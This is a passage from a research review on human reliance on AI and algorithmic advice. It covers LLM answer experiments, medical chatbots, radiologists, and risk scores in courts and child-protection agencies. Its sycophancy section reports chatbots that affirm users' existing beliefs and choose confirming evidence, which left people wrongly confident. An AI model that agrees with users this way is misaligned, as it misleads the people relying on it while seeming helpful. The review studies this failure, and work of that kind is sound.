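| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined: no AI | Declined: AI | Right: no AI | Right: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule stated once | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Rule stated once | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
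| Reminder with every question | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Reminder with every question | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI answer shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| AI answer shown automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Financial incentives made people with the AI more accurate in all three experiments. Where people could choose whether to ask the AI, the incentives made them ask slightly less often. In the last two experiments, they also declined to answer a little more often, but they still answered far too often. Under this rule, answering makes money on average only when a person is more likely to be right than wrong. In the experiment with reminders, people with the AI lost an average of about 6 cents per question, compared with about half a cent for people without it.

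In the last experiment, an answer appeared beside each question without people asking for it or conversing with anything, and they declined just as rarely. This suggests that having an answer available matters more than requesting one. Neither research team compared a chatbot with an older aid, such as a search engine or a one-word label, so the evidence does not show that fluency causes the effect. The students in Skitka's flight simulator deferred to a much simpler aid in the 1990s, so the clearly new feature of LLMs is the range of questions on which people can defer to them.

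### What deliberately wrong advice can show

Marcoccia and colleagues used wrong advice to rule out the explanation that people were sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. This works for the outcome, because the advice clearly made people less accurate. People who would have answered correctly by themselves gave wrong answers after seeing the AI's, so the AI did more than fill gaps in their knowledge.

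The study is weaker evidence that people behaved unreasonably. Participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail. Someone who has never seen a film, and who has usually had good answers from chatbots, has reason to expect a good answer about it. That expectation was also plausible, because when the researchers put the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the hardest question but were often right on the others.

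Marcoccia and colleagues also say that nobody has tested whether people stop declining to answer to the same degree when the AI is usually right. Saying "I don't know" less often would then usually be an improvement, and the harm would be limited to the few questions where the AI was wrong and the person would otherwise have stopped to check. For a hospital or a benefits agency, this is the most important case. The study also involved tiny amounts of money, and a wrong answer to a question such as the one about a turtle would not harm anyone.

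### How agreement confirms a mistake

In these experiments the AI often led people away from a right answer. A chatbot can also do harm by agreeing with a user who is already wrong. Researchers call this sycophancy, which *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* defines as output that affirms a user's stated belief whether or not it is correct.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, showed how sycophancy can mislead even a careful reasoner. They asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. In each of three rounds, participants typed a guess, rated their confidence in it and received another sequence from a chatbot (GPT-5.1). The rule was that all three numbers were even. A natural first guess is "even numbers that go up by two". The sequence 8-10-12 fits both that guess and the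 real rule, so it does not reveal the mistake, whereas 2-8-14 shows that the guess is wrong.

When the chatbot had no instructions about which sequences to choose, it tended to produce ones that fitted the participants' guesses. Only 5.9% of these participants found the rule, about the same as the 8.4% who found it when the researchers told the chatbot to confirm guesses. Among people who received random even-number sequences, 29.5% found it. Confidence rose by 5 points with the ordinary chatbot and fell by 57 points with random sequences, where most people saw their guess fail.

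The mathematics explains why confidence rises. Under Bayes' rule, a reasoner updates the probability of each hypothesis h after seeing data d:

p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × p(h)

Suppose the narrow guess allows 10 sequences and the real rule allows 1,000. If a person assumes that sequences are drawn at random from whatever the rule allows, any sequence that fits both is 100 times more likely under the narrow guess (1/10 against 1/1,000), so each one makes the guess look much better. The person is reasoning correctly from a false assumption. The chatbot picked the sequence to fit the guess, so the person is in effect counting their own opinion as new evidence.

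The standard measures of over-reliance miss this error because the person's first answer and the advice agree. A caseworker who wrongly suspects a family of hiding income, and asks a chatbot to help make sense of the file, could become more confident in her suspicion without changing her mind. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) describes the same problem among students, who may defer to an AI's feedback without noticing that it depends on their own earlier answers.

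Agreement does not always have this effect. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions on 30 kinds of task, from investing money to forecasting share prices. Their chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet talking to it brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together, and made answers slightly more accurate on tasks that had a correct one. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that it would push people apart. The effect was larger when the chatbot gave a greater share of opposing arguments or stated more facts. In the number puzzle, by contrast, people with the ordinary chatbot rarely saw anything that conflicted with their guess. Agreement seems most dangerous when all the evidence comes from the chatbot and none of it could prove the user wrong.

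### When people fail to get the answer

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) found in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* that people given a knowledgeable chatbot were much less accurate than the chatbot itself. If they had readily deferred to it, they should have been nearly as accurate. The study gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what care the patient needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and which conditions might explain the symptoms. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a health website.

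| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition.

In the transcripts, models named a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their rate with the full text. The researchers read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. When two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

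People also often left the relevant condition out of their final answers, even though the model had named it in the conversation. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. People listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking the good suggestions.

This is a failure of communication, because more deference would have improved the results. An answer counted as correct if any condition a participant listed was relevant, so someone who copied down everything the chatbot suggested would have scored about 69%, twice what participants achieved. Some users may still have followed a wrong suggestion, and one justified a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". But deference cannot explain why people left out correct answers that were on the screen, or why the model never received the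 facts it needed.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and current models have more medical knowledge. But even the 2024 models named a relevant condition almost every time they had the full scenario, so a lack of medical knowledge was not what held people back. A newer model would help if its questions were better and its main conclusion was harder to miss. Real patients may also find the task harder than these participants did, because they have no written summary of their symptoms to copy from.

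These results may differ so much from Shaw and Nave's because the tasks were different. A logic puzzle includes all the information needed to solve it and has one answer, so a person can ask the question and adopt the reply with almost no effort. A patient has to decide which symptoms to mention and then choose among several possibilities. A caseworker who asks a chatbot for a programme's income limit has a task like the puzzle, while one who describes a family's circumstances and asks what they qualify for has to make choices like the patient's.

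## The view that people disregard good advice

Participants in Bean and colleagues' medical study often left out a correct answer that the chatbot had given them. Some researchers think that ignoring good advice like this does more harm than following bad advice. Their case is strongest when a tool is accurate, because it then makes few errors for people to catch and gives many correct answers that they could wrongly reject.

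### Simple rules against experts

The oldest evidence for this view compares experts with formulas. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour in which a professional and a fixed statistical rule predicted the same thing. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the rules were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the professionals in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two did about equally well, which still favours the rule if it is cheaper.

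A rule has two advantages over a clinician. It gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same, whereas a clinician may judge them differently from one day to the next. The rule's weights also come from past outcomes, which clinicians often never learn.

Paul Meehl, who began this line of research, also gave the best-known objection to it. A formula might predict very well whether a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Professionals sometimes know such facts. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) counted only eight studies out of 136 that favoured clinicians over formulas, and thought chance and the clinicians' extra information explained most of these. This supports overriding a tool because of a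 specific fact it did not take into account, but not because of a general feeling that it is wrong.

These studies compare a professional working alone with a rule used alone. They show how much people could lose by ignoring a rule, but not whether people ignore it when they can see its answer.

### What happens when people see an algorithm err

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this view in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). They asked people to forecast how well real MBA students had done, using facts from the students' applications. A statistical model made forecasts from the same kind of information. Some participants first saw the model's forecasts and errors, some made their own forecasts and saw their errors, and the rest did both or neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or their own.

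The model was more accurate than the participants, but those who had watched it make forecasts were much less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it outperform them. In another experiment, participants chose between the model's forecasts and a different participant's. Seeing the model err still made them less likely to choose it, so pride in their own judgement can't be the whole explanation. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

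People may also judge advisers by how often their advice turns out better, rather than by its average result. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports that experienced participants, when asked to advise others, favoured the option that was better most of the time, even when it was worse on average. If doctors think the same way, they may undervalue a tool that usually does slightly worse than they do but prevents a rare disaster.

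In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers let people adjust a model's forecasts of students' test scores. In one experiment, fewer than half of participants used the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, but about 70% used it when they could move each forecast by up to two percentile points. Giving people this control does little harm to accuracy, because an adjustment that small can add at most two points to a forecast's error, and the model's average error was 17.5 points. Many serious decisions don't allow small adjustments, though, such as when a judge must either detain or release a defendant.

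Customers also seem to like advice more when a person is involved. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports a field experiment at a bank in which involving a banker made AI investment advice more appealing, mostly because of how customers felt about the banker's presence. Giving bankers the final say did not lower the quality of the advice.

### When people prefer the algorithm's advice

Other experiments have found that people rely more on advice when they think it comes from an algorithm. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked participants to estimate a person's weight from a photograph, then showed them advice and let them revise. Everyone saw the same number, which was close to the truth. On average, participants moved 45% of the way toward the advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it and 30% when they thought it came from other people. The preference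 also appeared in forecasts of which songs would be popular and whether two people would be attracted to each other. Logg and colleagues also asked other researchers to predict the results, and those researchers expected algorithm aversion.

The findings differ partly because some participants had seen the algorithm fail and others had not. Logg's participants had no feedback on its accuracy, and Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion to the algorithm mainly among people who had received such feedback. Similarly, *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) found that people followed investment advice from ChatGPT more often than advice from a financial professional, but this preference weakened when they saw how the investments were doing along the way. But Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment by Dijkstra in which people kept agreeing with an "expert system" after it had made mistakes.

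Whether people prefer an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg's participants preferred an algorithm to another person, but the preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, which is the choice a doctor or caseworker usually faces. An experiment that compares two outside advisers can therefore find a preference for algorithms among people who would still overrule one at work.

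Expertise also reduced reliance on algorithmic advice. In the last of Logg's experiments, professionals who regularly made forecasts gave it less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate. These experts trusted their own judgement too much, although experts do have more reason than novices to trust theirs. Judges and child-protection staff also override risk scores, but they have reasons to do so at work that forecasting experiments don't include.

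The kind of task may explain some of the remaining differences. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a meta-analysis described by MIT Sloan (2025), proposes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and when the task doesn't require treating them as individuals. People are therefore more willing to use AI to forecast share prices than to diagnose their own skin cancer.

The claim that people dislike algorithms as such is weak. *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?* reports little evidence of aversion in judge-advisor experiments, where people can move part of the way towards the advice. Darrah, Cheung and colleagues found that people appreciated algorithmic advice in *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*. The stronger claim is that people give too little weight to good advice from any source. Even the participants who thought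 an algorithm had estimated the weight in the photograph moved less than halfway towards a nearly correct answer. A study described in the University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) also found that people adapted to advice but used it less than they could have.

### Why radiologists gained nothing from accurate predictions

The most detailed evidence on professionals comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023, last revised November 2025). The researchers hired professional radiologists to read past chest X-rays and estimate the probability of various diseases. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predicted probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. They judged the radiologists' estimates against those of a panel of specialists.

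The AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists. But seeing its predictions did not improve their performance on average, while seeing the patient's history did. The 2023 version of the paper reported that the predictions helped when the AI was confident and made radiologists less accurate when it was uncertain, and that these effects offset each other on average.

Agarwal and colleagues trace the missing improvement to two mistakes in how radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own opinion. In simplified form, their model is:

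odds after seeing the AI = odds before × L^b

Here L is how many times more likely the AI's output is if the patient has the disease than if not, given what the radiologist has already noticed. The exponent b is the weight the radiologist gives the AI, where 1 is correct and 0 means ignoring the AI. The first mistake was to give the AI's predictions too little weight, with b below 1.

The radiologists' second mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both come from the same image. If a radiologist already suspects pneumonia because of a faint shadow, and the AI's high score reflects the same shadow, the score adds little evidence. A radiologist who treats it as independent evidence uses too large an L.

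An invented example shows how the mistakes interact. A radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 4. Taken by itself, the AI's output is eight times more likely in patients with pneumonia than in those without. If the AI has picked up something she could not see, L really is 8. If it has mostly picked up the shadow she has already considered, L is only 2. A radiologist who makes both mistakes uses 8 in either case and gives it half the correct weight:

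| | AI adds new information | AI mostly repeats what she saw |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value of L | 8 | 2 |
| Correct probability | 67% | 33% |
| Her probability | 41% | 41% |

She adjusts her estimate too little in the first case and too much in the second, so telling her to trust the AI more would improve her answer in the first case but worsen it in the second. To do better, she would have to know when the AI had found something new, and she can't tell that from a single probability on a screen.

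This also explains how radiologists can underweight AI in this experiment and still follow wrong suggestions in the one by Dratsch and colleagues. Someone who always moves part of the way towards the advice will move too far when it is wrong and not far enough when it is right. Which error does more harm depends on how often the tool is right. The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues is better evidence of what happens with a good tool, because it used the real predictions of a working system, whereas Dratsch's team planted wrong suggestions. But Agarwal's radiologists were reading old cases, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

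### Giving each case to one or the other

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is best to give each case either to the AI or to a radiologist, and only rarely to a radiologist assisted by AI. For example, the AI could read the X-rays on which it is most confident, and radiologists could read the rest without seeing its predictions. This would keep the AI's accuracy on the cases it handles well and spare radiologists the uncertain predictions that made their readings worse.

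One of the paper's co-authors, Pranav Rajpurkar, has developed the idea with the cardiologist Eric Topol. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) describes a 2025 editorial in which they argue for clearly separating the roles of AI and radiologists. "We're stuck between distrust and dependence," Rajpurkar said. One option is to divide the work by stage, with the AI preparing the patient's background before a radiologist interprets the scan. But Rajpurkar said in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* that systems able to handle the full range of a senior trainee's work did not yet exist.

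The drawback of dividing cases is that nobody checks the ones the AI handles. If it is confidently wrong about a scan, no radiologist will see the mistake. A hospital would therefore need good evidence that the AI's confidence is reliable for its own patients. It would also need a way to spot the cases where the patient's history matters, because that history helped radiologists and the AI didn't have it.

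### Why stated dislike may not predict behaviour

In some surveys, people say they distrust AI, which could suggest that they will ignore its advice. The psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes tested this in three experiments with more than 1,250 people, published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. *Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov, 2026) reports that participants first said whether they would rather have financial advice from a person or an AI, and most chose a person. They then made an investment decision with real money at stake, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could change the amount.

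Participants moved their investments about as much after AI advice as after human advice. In one of the experiments, which also measured trust, people who trusted AI less were more likely to want a human adviser, but the AI's recommendations influenced them no less.

Earlier results from the project suggest an exception. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023) reported two experiments in which people made investment decisions, one with 138 people over 32 rounds and the other with 578 over 26. The average weight of advice was 0.43 and did not differ between human and AI advisers, but people with a strong preference for one kind of adviser gave that adviser more weight. The average preference was 57 on a scale where 50 meant indifference and 100 a strong preference for a human, so most participants may not have disliked AI enough to change their decisions.

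The two questions also ask people to judge different things. Someone who says they prefer a human adviser is comparing two kinds of adviser in general, and may be thinking about jobs, privacy or the pleasure of talking to a person. Someone given a recommendation is judging whether it makes sense. In Musso's second experiment, people's intention to take advice from a source was a better predictor of what they did than their preference between sources.

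Dislike may matter more when people decide whether to consult an AI. Musso and Kappes assigned the advisers, so nobody could avoid the AI. In *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, most people chose the financial professional when given a choice, even though participants who received ChatGPT's recommendations followed them more often. A doctor who dislikes AI may therefore never open an optional chatbot, yet give normal weight to a risk score that appears automatically in every patient's record.

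Musso and Kappes did not test whether the AI's advice was good, so their results can't show whether people relied on it too much or too little. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had participants choose between two index funds, one better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Paid human advisers had a smaller effect. The chatbot was just as influential when participants learned that a bank provided it and had an interest in their choice.

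## The view that the workplace decides how advice is used

Experiments have found that people sometimes follow wrong advice and sometimes ignore right advice. Some researchers who study courts and public agencies think that both habits vary with working conditions and that neither is a fixed feature of how people treat machines. They argue that reliance depends on people's workload, what they stand to lose from each decision, what information they have that the tool lacks, and who gets blamed when something goes wrong. If they are right, how often students or online workers defer to a tool is a poor guide to how often a judge, caseworker or doctor will.

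Fear of blame can affect how people use advice. A judge who releases a defendant who then kills someone may see the case in the news, but a judge who jails a harmless defendant will probably never find out. A low risk score may make a release easier to defend, and a high one may make it harder. Either way, the score affects the decision even if the judge doubts its accuracy. A doctor who fears a malpractice suit may reason similarly, but someone judging hotel reviews online for 12 cents each has no reason to.

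### Risk scores at sentencing

Virginia's courts began using risk scores in sentencing in the early 2000s. For people convicted of nonviolent felonies, a low score led to a recommendation to keep them out of jail or prison. For sex offenders, a high score raised the top of the recommended range. Judges could disregard both. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) measured the scores' influence by comparing defendants just on either side of a cutoff, who should be alike in most other respects. Nonviolent offenders just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. So the scores influenced judges, but judges still diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion.

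Higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. For nonviolent offenders these changes cancelled out, so the overall use of jail and prison stayed the same. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the scores had helped judges pick out the people most likely to reoffend. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) again found no detectable gain in public safety and no reduction in incarceration.

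This is partly because judges and the tool treated age differently. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the increase was 15 points. Someone counting overrides would record much of this leniency as under-reliance. But a sentencing judge may lawfully consider how blameworthy a person is as well as how likely they are to reoffend, so many of these judges may have accepted the prediction and still thought the recommended sentence too harsh.

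Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scores changed racial disparities statewide, although their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. But disparities grew in the courts where the scores had the most influence. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more likely to be lenient with a high-scoring white defendant than with a Black defendant who had the same score.

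For sex offenders, the state had introduced the scores to allow longer sentences, but sentences fell overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges politically if the person reoffended. Many of the judges they interviewed said that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for a judge than jailing someone who would not have. The interviews make this explanation plausible, but the sentencing data can't confirm it.

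### Judges who override bail recommendations

A disagreement about aims is less likely to explain what judges do at bail hearings. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city where the law required judges to release most defendants while minimising missed court dates and new arrests. Judges saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. Across 37,855 cases, they overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. The tool still affected their decisions, since release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detain.

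To find out whether the overrides helped, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. They matched the release rates because a strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one simply by freeing fewer defendants. They also had to estimate what the detained defendants would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift, so the judges' defendants were alike on average. The researchers could therefore plot misconduct against release rates across the 62 judges and extend the line to estimate misconduct if everyone were released.

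On this measure, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These figures depend on the extrapolation, though several other ways of extrapolating gave similar results. If the researchers had not used the random assignment, the data would have been consistent with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

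The better and worse judges overrode the tool about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court could not use override rates to identify the better ones. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and defendants' finances, and the worse ones on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

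This result counts against a strong version of the workplace view. These judges all worked in the same court with the same tool, yet most did badly and a few did well. The workplace may determine how often people override a tool, but whether the overrides are right still depends partly on individual skill.

### When the score offers cover

Incentives change how judges use the same tool. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct barely changed. The judges had learned nothing new about the algorithm in those weeks, so concern about voters is the most likely explanation.

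In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. *Who decides?*, McKay's (2025) plain-language account of the research, explains that the recommendation had this effect even though the underlying risk prediction had not changed. Albright argues that the recommendation reduced judges' liability for mistakes. Another possible explanation is that a recommendation is easier to act on than a score. Either way, an experiment that measures only how well people use a prediction would miss this effect.

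### The Dane County trial

The studies of Virginia and the mid-Atlantic city relied on existing court records. Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, which scores arrested people from 1 to 6 on their risk of missing court and of being arrested again. Clerks calculated the scores for everyone but gave them to the court only if the case number ended in an even digit (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) summarise the trial's final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*.

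Commissioners, the court officials who set bail, moved modestly toward the recommendations. The table shows their decisions for people who scored 5 for risk of new criminal activity.

| Decision | Score available | Score not available |
|---|---|---|
| Release on a signed promise, with no payment | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
| Higher cash bail | 25% | 23% |

These changes had no measurable effect on other outcomes. In the group with scores, 28% of people were involved in new criminal activity, compared with 27% in the group without. Missed court dates, violent offences, days in jail and racial fairness did not differ significantly either. In an early analysis of 1,891 cases, Imai and colleagues found what they called only suggestive evidence that the scores made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores.

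Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The scores were poor predictors of who would miss court. Bail also seemed to have little effect, since they estimated that the commissioner's decision would change the behavior of only about 5% of arrested people. If so, whether commissioners relied on the scores too much or too little hardly affected crime or court attendance, though it could still matter to someone who had to find $500.

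### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide whether to investigate each report of child abuse or neglect. Since 2016 they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (2026) describes as the first automated predictive model to assist such decisions. The tool uses linked government records to estimate the risk that the child will later be removed from home, and shows a score from 1 to 20. The highest scores trigger a default recommendation to investigate.

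Some time after the launch, the county discovered that a technical fault had been feeding the tool some wrong inputs, so staff had unknowingly seen wrong scores for some families. Most of the errors were mild. The fault gave researchers an unplanned version of a laboratory experiment with planted errors, involving real families.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores that staff should have seen. They found that the tool had changed the staff's decisions, but that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding the recommendation required a supervisor's approval. Staff could check the score against other sources, including the caller's account and the family's records, which may have led them to a different view.

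This is some of the best evidence that professionals can catch a machine's errors at work, but it has limits. A "wrong" score here is one the tool miscalculated, and even the correct score could have been a bad prediction for a particular child. Staff followed wrong scores less often, but those scores may still have influenced them. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found no evidence that longer-serving staff were better at compensating for the errors. It also found that exposure to the fault was linked to race, which helped to explain why staff investigated Black and white children with the same displayed score at different rates.

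Kawakami and colleagues (2022) interviewed Allegheny's staff and observed their work to learn how they decided when to rely on the tool. Staff drew on details of a family's situation that the model did not include, and on their own beliefs about where it tended to go wrong. They also described pressure from their organisation over how they used it. Some saw a mismatch between the tool's predictions of long-term removal from home and their own task of judging whether a child was in danger now. A person who overrides a score for this reason may still think that it is an accurate prediction of removal.

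### What caseworkers say when they see a score

Interviews depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, instead analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. The county had recently introduced a tool that also gave scores from 1 to 20, and it let randomly chosen teams see the scores. These teams discussed each report before looking at its score, then made their final decision.

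Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. "That's a very neutral number for me," one said of a 12. This was partly reasonable. The score estimated the child's chance of entering care within two years, which was below 5% for every score under 9, varied only moderately across the middle of the scale, and was only 35% even at a score of 20. But the screen also showed the percentage for each score, and teams never discussed these percentages or agreed on a level of risk that would justify an investigation.

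Caseworkers accepted a score without question when it matched their own judgment. When it didn't, they usually looked for reasons why the tool might be wrong. Some of these were facts that were not available to the tool, such as that a family was already seeing a social worker. Meehl's example of the man with the broken leg supports overriding a prediction for that kind of reason. Others were guesses about how the tool worked. For instance, some caseworkers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, although the tool did not use them.

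Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed a decision. In both, the team had planned not to open a new investigation but became more cautious after seeing a high score (16 in one case, 20 in the other). In another discussion, caseworkers worried that a supervisor might reverse their decision "because of the score". These discussions fit the idea that people respond to scores that could later make them look careless, but three discussions are not much evidence.

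The researchers also found no significant association between scores and final decisions, which they took as confirmation that the scores rarely changed anyone's mind. Caseworkers and the tool both drew on a family's history, so their judgements could have matched even if nobody had looked at the score. The lack of association therefore also suggests that caseworkers based their decisions mostly on the new allegation, which the tool did not take into account.

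The study did not follow what happened to the children, so the transcripts cannot show whether the caseworkers were right. Mistakes at this stage can be serious. According to *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. The meetings also took place soon after the tool was introduced, and the caseworkers knew researchers were recording them.

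A trial in another county, Northampton, had a different result. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) evaluated 4,752 referrals there, where supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual case records. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no evidence that racial disparities widened.

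The results may have differed because Northampton's supervisors received the score with the file, whereas Douglas County's teams saw it after they had reached a view, and people tend to defend views they already hold. But the counties also used different tools at different stages of a case, and supervisors made the decisions in Northampton while teams made them in Douglas County. The average effect elsewhere seems to be small. *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) found that adopting risk scores across 121 counties in eight states lowered confirmed maltreatment among investigated children by around 1%, mainly among lower-risk children and among Black and Hispanic children.

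### Officials who follow advice that fits a stereotype

Local knowledge can improve on a score, but officials may also mistake prejudice for knowledge. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands. They looked for automation bias by comparing how often people followed the same prediction from an algorithm and from a human expert. They also looked for "selective adherence", the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about a group.

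In the first experiment, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the human expert. The second, with 904 participants, had the same result, but people were more likely to follow advice that fitted a stereotype about an ethnic minority, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. A tool that treats every group equally could still lead to unequal decisions if officials accept its warnings about one group and question those about another. The pattern resembles what Stevenson and Doleac found in Virginia, where judges made more exceptions to high scores for white defendants.

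The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after a national scandal in which Dutch authorities used a discriminatory algorithm to handle childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, events at work changed how officials used advice. But the civil servants also differed from the earlier participants in training and experience, and the researchers had not tested any civil servants before the scandal. Professional training might have produced the same result even without it.

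### Advice in busy clinics

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Before seeing the specialist, some patients answered a chatbot's questions about their symptoms. The chatbot then produced a report with a medical history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who used the chatbot by themselves and 4.4 minutes for those who did not use it.

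Tao and colleagues checked whether doctors were copying the chatbot's judgement. They trained a classifier to distinguish the notes of doctors who had seen a report from those of doctors who had not, and it did little better than chance. The groups' notes on diagnoses, tests and treatment also did not differ significantly. They regard these results as compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's output.

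The trial gives this view only limited support. The researchers had doctors read each report on the patient's phone to stop them from pasting its text into their notes, and the doctors spent an average of 15 seconds on it. The classifier could detect a general change in how doctors wrote or what they decided, but not a few cases in which a doctor accepted a wrong diagnosis. By the trial's figures, the diagnoses doctors recorded agreed with the report at least 92% of the time, but agreement alone does not show that the report influenced them. The researchers did not plant errors or establish the correct diagnosis, so the trial can't measure over-reliance. It does show that a hospital can get some benefit from AI while making wholesale copying difficult.

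One emergency department had difficulty getting doctors to look at the advice at all. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a four-week study of 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one of which had an assistant built on several LLMs. Reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate, but the share of doctors using the assistant fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Each additional hour on shift lowered the odds that a doctor would open it by 28%. At that rate, a doctor who opened it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 29% four hours later. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

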